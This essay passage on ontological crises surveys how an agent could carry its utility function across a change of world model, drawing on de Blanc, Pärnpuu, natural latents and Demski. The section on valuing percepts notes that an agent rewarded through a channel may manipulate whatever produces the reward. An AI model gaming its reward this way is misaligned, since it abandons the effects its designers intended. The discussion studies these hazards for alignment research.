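His method looks for a translation map, φ, that assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old ones. A new state's utility is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. If φ gives a new state a probability of 0.5 for an old state with utility 0 and 0.5 for one with utility 1, the new state's utility is 0.5. The map runs from new to old because the new states lack utilities.

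To choose φ, de Blanc also builds a map from old states to new ones. He calls it φ⁻¹, though it need not be an exact inverse. He then adjusts both maps so that each model can stand in for the other as well as possible, in two respects:

- **The effects of actions.** Start from a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back. This should come close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction.
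- **Sensor readings.** Let A₀ and A₁ be the tables that give the probability of each reading in each old and new state. Then A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as the prediction gives less probability to what really happens. (The formula he prints for the sensor readings multiplies tables whose sizes don't fit, but his description in words is clear.)

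In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Standing at the right end has a utility of 1 and standing anywhere else has 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc thinks the most plausible answer is that it should still stand at the right end. He allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might stand one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than it expected. His program found several maps that small adjustments couldn't improve, and this was the best from ten runs:

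| Place in the new corridor | Counterpart in the old corridor | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The translation preserves the goal but loses other information. Translating the middle place into the old model and back gives the middle place only 28 per cent of the time, and otherwise nearly always one of its neighbours. Predictions made through the old model are also inaccurate. Moving right from the middle place leads to the fourth place, but the predicted probability of this is only 36 per cent, while that of reaching the right end is about 50 per cent. The agent can ignore these errors because it cares only about the right end, where the translation is exact.

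### What keeps right from becoming left

De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. This seems to risk the problem we had with Vera and Ivo, whose preferences matched perfectly if we paired her pleasure with his pain. A corridor has much the same structure from either end, so φ might match the new right end with the old left end.

φ can't map the new right end to the old left end, because de Blanc treats the agent's actions and sensor readings as fixed features of its body, with the same names in both models. At the new right end, the new model gives the reading "right end" a probability of one. If φ mapped this place to the old left end, the old model would give that reading a probability of zero, and the divergence would be infinite. The fixed names link both models to the world, and a translator of Vera's and Ivo's states had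 no such link.

De Blanc's method is also limited to models that share the same symbols, but new theories often come with new instruments. If Ruth learns neuroscience and gains access to a brain scanner, she will have readings that her old picture of Joan never predicted. The problems de Blanc leaves to others include replaced sensors and motors, time steps of different lengths, continuous models, and efficient ways to find maps between large ontologies. He calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

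He also wonders whether two models are needed at all. Programmers could write a single model, give utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest. But the agent would then need a good way of generalising, and the corridor example shows how much could depend on that.

### Ten steps where there was one

Readers of de Blanc's paper have objected that an agent should rarely have to construct φ, because the evidence for a new theory usually indicates how to translate the old one. Special relativity, for instance, came with a rule for combining velocities. The objection is fair, but the evidence may not settle the whole translation. An agent that counts four moves from one end of the corridor to the other learns that there is an extra place and knows which places are the ends, but it doesn't learn which inner place is the extra one. De Blanc's map is blurred at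 those inner places.

A more serious objection concerns values that come in degrees. Suppose an agent thinks the world is a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and values each position at its number. It then finds there are a hundred positions, ten for each old one. If every new position takes the value of the old one that contains it, positions 30 to 39 are all worth 3 and position 40 is worth 4. The agent would gain nothing by moving from 30 to 39, but a whole unit by moving from 39 to 40.

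It seems more natural for the value to rise evenly. If position x is worth (x − 4.5)/10, each step is worth 0.1, and each group of ten still has the average value that the old position had. Many other functions also keep those averages. The suggested way to choose among them is to assign a prior probability to every possible utility function, favouring smooth, symmetrical or simple ones, and pick the most probable function that keeps the averages.

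De Blanc's map can already avoid flat stretches, because it allows a new state to have several counterparts. Suppose the agent in the corridor values the four old places at 1, 2, 3 and 4. His map gives the five new places values of 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4, whereas evenly spaced values would be 1, 1.75, 2.5, 3.25 and 4. Both sets rank the places in the same order, but they represent different preferences between gambles. Under either set, a 70 per cent chance of the left end and a 30 per cent chance of the right end is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9. The agent would therefore prefer the second place for certain if it is worth 2, as on De Blanc's map, but would prefer the gamble if the second place is worth 1.75.

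The old utility function doesn't determine how to value places in the new corridor. In the old corridor, the second place was both one step from the left end and a third of the way along. In the new corridor, the place one step from the left end is only a quarter of the way along. The agent never had to distinguish between these two reasons for valuing a place. A prior that favours smoothness supplies an answer, but someone has to choose the prior.

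### Pärnpuu's three grades

Pärnpuu argues that "ontological crisis" covers several problems that differ greatly in difficulty. He divides the crises in which the agent's model becomes more or less detailed into three grades:

| Grade | Example | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge laws | Heat and the motion of molecules | Observation, and a law that links the old term to a new one |
| Multiple realisation | Blue eyes and the various combinations of genes that produce them | More observation in some cases, an understanding of the theories in others |
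| Incommensurability | Mass in Newton's theory and in Einstein's | An understanding of both theories |

He places multiple realisation above bridge laws because no simple bridge law can guarantee that the agent picks the right concept when the new vocabulary offers several. This would be a serious difficulty if the agent had to replace each old term with a new one, but de Blanc's method only has to map each new state to an old one, and it can map many new states to the same old one.

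Pärnpuu discusses a machine whose goal is to make as many diamonds as possible, where a diamond consists of carbon atoms with a certain kind of bond. The machine then learns that atoms contain smaller particles, and that an atom with six protons is carbon whether it has six, seven or eight neutrons. It can classify all of these as "carbon atom" and give diamonds made from any of them the same utility, without having to decide which kind its programmers meant. Fodor's list of the kinds of money is endless, which may prevent economics from reducing to physics, but an agent that valued money could still value each kind as before, provided that it recognised the kind when it came across one.

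An agent may find it hard to recognise what it values in an unfamiliar form. If it knows of only one gene for blue eyes, it will misjudge people whose blue eyes come from another gene, but it can correct this mistake by looking at their eyes. Looking will help less if it wants to prevent pain and meets a creature with an unfamiliar brain. Having many realisers isn't an obstacle in itself, but there are hard problems in this grade, which come from not knowing how to classify a new state.

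Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, prove a result that also needs only a one-way map. They consider an AI system that is trying to learn a person's values but describes events using different, perhaps richer, features than she does. The person values a course of events by adding up its features, weighted by how much she likes each one. If a linear rule calculates her features from the system's, the system can represent her values exactly. Suppose Ruth gives 3 points to each day on which Joan is happy, while the system distinguishes calm days from elated ones. The number of happy days is the number of calm days plus the number of elated days, so the system gives 3 points to each kind. Two calm days and one elated day are worth 9 points in either vocabulary. The rule doesn't have to work in reverse, and here it can't, because Ruth's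 count of three happy days isn't enough to work out how many were calm.

The system learns from Ruth's feedback, so the rule must also give the right result for what she believes she saw, which may differ from what happened. Her feedback must also be varied enough to identify her values. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person evaluates computer code and never notices a security flaw. That person's feedback is equally consistent with liking security flaws and with the person's real values.

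### When a map must exist

These results say what follows if there is a suitable map. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that there will be. They suppose that two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, but explain the connection between those parts by different hidden variables. The first agent's variable is certain to be a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent uses, if and only if it meets two conditions:

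- **Mediation.** Once we know the variable, neither part of the world tells us anything more about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out the variable.

The conditions are sufficient because if the second agent's variable explains the connection between the two parts, it must capture everything they have in common, and redundancy ensures that this includes the first agent's variable. Redundancy is also necessary because the second agent could use the complete state of one part as its hidden variable, so the first agent's variable must be readable from that part alone.

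Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is temperature. Any sizeable portion of a gas in equilibrium gives almost the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, the details of two well-separated portions are almost independent. Wentworth and Lorell show that their results still hold approximately when the conditions hold only approximately. These results bear on de Blanc's agent, which had to control a temperature. If the agent's new quantum theory makes the same predictions about separate portions of the gas and explains how those portions are connected, the theory's variables must determine the temperature, even if the theory has no clearly defined atoms.

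Joan's mood might pass the same test. Suppose Ruth can tell Joan's mood from either Joan's phone call on Sunday or her letter on Monday, and the two have nothing else in common. Then any theory of Joan that explains why her calls and letters are correlated must determine her mood. In practice, they will also share her news and turns of phrase, so the conditions hold only roughly at best. The bliss of Joan's soul fails the test because neither the call nor the letter reveals it, and a later theory may leave it out.

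Wentworth and Lorell point out that variables of this kind don't always exist. Their guarantee also applies only where the old and new theories make the same predictions. The agent in the corridor used to expect to get from one end to the other in three moves and now expects to need four, so its predictions have changed.

*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) requires that, when one model is translated into another, an action have the same utility in the translated state as in the original. If the translation also preserves the effects of actions, the best policies in the two models correspond. This condition doesn't tell us how to value a new state that doesn't translate any old one. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) considers defining a goal's meaning as the ranking of policies it produces, and discusses changes to a model of the world that leave the best behaviour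 the same. For example, a driver's model of a familiar town can leave out the bicycle paths, because they make no difference to her route. If she buys a bicycle, the best routes in the models with and without the paths will differ, so whether the models agree depends on what she is able to do.

### Newton's mass

Pärnpuu takes his third grade from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued in 1962 that a new universal theory completely replaces the ontology of the old one. The new theory may keep a word such as "mass" but change its meaning, and no logical relation connects the old concept to the new one. Newton's and Einstein's theories both account well for planetary motion, but they use different concepts. Pärnpuu concludes that neither bridge laws nor further observation can carry a goal across such a change, and that an agent would need some understanding of the theories to do so.

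But de Blanc's method compares what the two theories predict about the same readings and actions, without deriving one theory's concepts from the other's. Pärnpuu himself says that shared empirical knowledge still connects theories that are incommensurable in Feyerabend's sense, so incommensurability of this kind need not prevent us from finding a map. Someone who thinks that theories also shape what we observe could object that the readings change with the theory too, in which case the method would have no common readings on which to compare the theories.

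Newton's concept of mass has two partial counterparts in Einstein's theory. In Newton's theory, a body's mass equals its momentum divided by its velocity, and it is the same at every speed. In Einstein's theory, no single quantity has both properties. When a proton travels at 87 per cent of the speed of light, its rest mass is unchanged, but its momentum divided by its velocity is twice as large as when it is slow. An agent that had to maximise the total mass in a laboratory could count either quantity. If it counted the second, it would have a reason to build a particle accelerator, because speeding up particles would increase the total.

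The warmth of chillies and fires raised a similar question, which we could approach by asking why people had valued warmth. An artificial agent that has only a utility function defined on masses has no further reason to consult, though its programmers may have had one. If they wanted the mass as ballast, for example, the accelerator is plainly a mistake, but the agent could know this only if they had given it information beyond its utility function.

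Other new states resemble nothing in the old ontology. Suppose a robot would rather have ten units of some resource for certain than an even chance of twenty. It then discovers a second resource that its old model didn't include. Its old utility function doesn't determine whether it should want the second resource, or how cautious it should be about it. De Blanc's φ can't leave this undetermined, because the probabilities for each new state have to add up to one. It therefore maps every new state to some mixture of the old ones, even a state that resembles none of them.

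### A soul in de Blanc's method

The devout Ruth has the reverse problem, because her old ontology contained something the new one lacks. Suppose her old model had three states: Joan is alive, Joan is dead and in bliss, or Joan is dead and not in bliss. Bliss was worth 1 and its absence 0. Both lasted forever, and Ruth thought them equally likely. In her new model, Joan is either alive or dead. The only sensor reading is whether Joan answers the phone.

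"Dead" now has to correspond to bliss with some probability p, and to its absence with probability 1 − p. Whether Joan answers the phone doesn't fix p, since she answers in neither case. Comparing effects does fix it, but for a poor reason. In the old model, a soul in bliss stays in bliss. If we predict this through the new model, by translating "in bliss" as "dead" and back again, we get bliss with probability only p. For a soul that isn't in bliss, we get the right answer with probability 1 − p. The total divergence from these two errors is −log p − log(1 − p), which is smallest when p is one half.

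The method gives Joan's death a utility of 0.5, however she dies and whatever sort of life she has led. This number reflects only the symmetry of the two states Ruth no longer believes in. She could keep making decisions with it, but it would be misleading to say her wish for Joan's bliss had survived. The method always produces a map, and the total divergence measures how well the two models fit, not whether the thing she valued is still there. The corridor's map also had errors, but they didn't affect what the agent wanted.

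An agent might also reject the new ontology. Pärnpuu reports Yudkowsky's suggestion that if the diamond machine can't reinterpret its goal, it may assume that the world is still made of indivisible atoms and that its evidence for smaller particles is an illusion. It would then keep its goal exactly as it was, but try to make diamonds in other possible worlds instead of the one it is in.

### Valuing the readings themselves

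An agent's designer can avoid this problem by defining utility over percepts, the agent's sensor readings. An agent can replace its theory of what causes the readings without changing the set of possible readings, so its utility function never needs translating. De Blanc mentions AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which always tries to maximise the numbers that arrive on its reward channel.

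De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the reward is only a proxy for those effects. The agent may learn to manipulate whatever produces the reward. If Ruth wanted only to hear Joan laughing on the phone, a recording would satisfy her, and it would still satisfy her however her beliefs about souls or neurons changed. But Ruth wants Joan to be happy, not just to hear her laugh.

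His own method instead uses percepts as evidence about which old state a new one resembles, and it still assigns utility to the states. If Ruth used Joan's laughter this way, it would help her work out what "Joan is happy" corresponds to in a new theory, but recorded laughter would be worthless to her once she knew it was recorded.

### Values placed on propositions

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, rejects an assumption behind much of this discussion, that an agent's utility function must apply to complete physical descriptions of the world. If it did, and the world were made of quarks, someone who valued beauty would need a utility function that could detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Demski prefers Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework, in which beliefs and preferences apply to propositions. Neither "Joan is happy" nor "there is a quark here"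 has to be more basic than the other. Complete descriptions of the world need not exist, because it may always be possible to add detail to a proposition.

The values must still be coherent. If we divide a proposition into cases, its value has to equal the average value of the cases, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Ruth values "Joan is happy" at 10. She then learns that happiness goes with one neural pattern 80 per cent of the time and with another 20 per cent of the time. The values of the two cases must satisfy

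10 = 0.8 × (value of happiness with the first pattern) + 0.2 × (value of happiness with the second).

She could value both cases at 10, as Arbital's principle recommends by default. She could also value the first at 12 and the second at 2, since 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10. Much as with the line of a hundred positions, the new values only have to keep the old average, so she needs some other basis for choosing among them.

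Still, Demski's proposal improves on de Blanc's in one respect. Ruth keeps her values when she learns about neurons, without having to find a translation first. She can still believe and value the proposition "Joan is happy", and act on it while she decides about the two patterns. She faces smaller questions about how to value each new distinction rather than a single crisis, and she can postpone many of them.

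A reviewer whose comments appear with *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* agrees that the problem is real but thinks the framework only hints at a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and explain how the agent revises the propositions' values as it makes observations. The reviewer also doubts that we need to give up utility functions, and says that infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that allows for beliefs too vague to have exact probabilities, solves the problem while keeping a utility function, though with caveats of its own.

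Souls are a harder test of the proposal than neurons are. "Joan's soul is in bliss" is still a proposition after Ruth loses her faith. If she thinks it has a one in a thousand chance of being true, she can value it as highly as ever, but it will have little effect on what she does. On this account, her beliefs have changed but her values haven't. She still wants Joan's soul to be in bliss and thinks it almost certainly isn't, like someone who has been looking for a sister and finds that he probably never had one. This describes a grieving believer better than a utility of 0.5 does.

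If she becomes certain that there are no souls, the framework no longer gives the proposition a value. The value was an average over the ways the proposition could be true, each weighted by how likely it would be if the proposition were true, and those weights are undefined when the proposition has probability zero.

Either way, she still has to decide how much to care about Joan's contentment in this life. If she always valued it for its own sake, she still can. But suppose she valued it at 5 only because she took it as a sign that Joan had an even chance of a bliss worth 10. Without that belief, its value to her falls to almost nothing. She may be horrified at this and start to value Joan's contentment for its own sake, but coherence alone doesn't require her to, and her old preferences give her no reason to prefer it to anything else that Joan might have.
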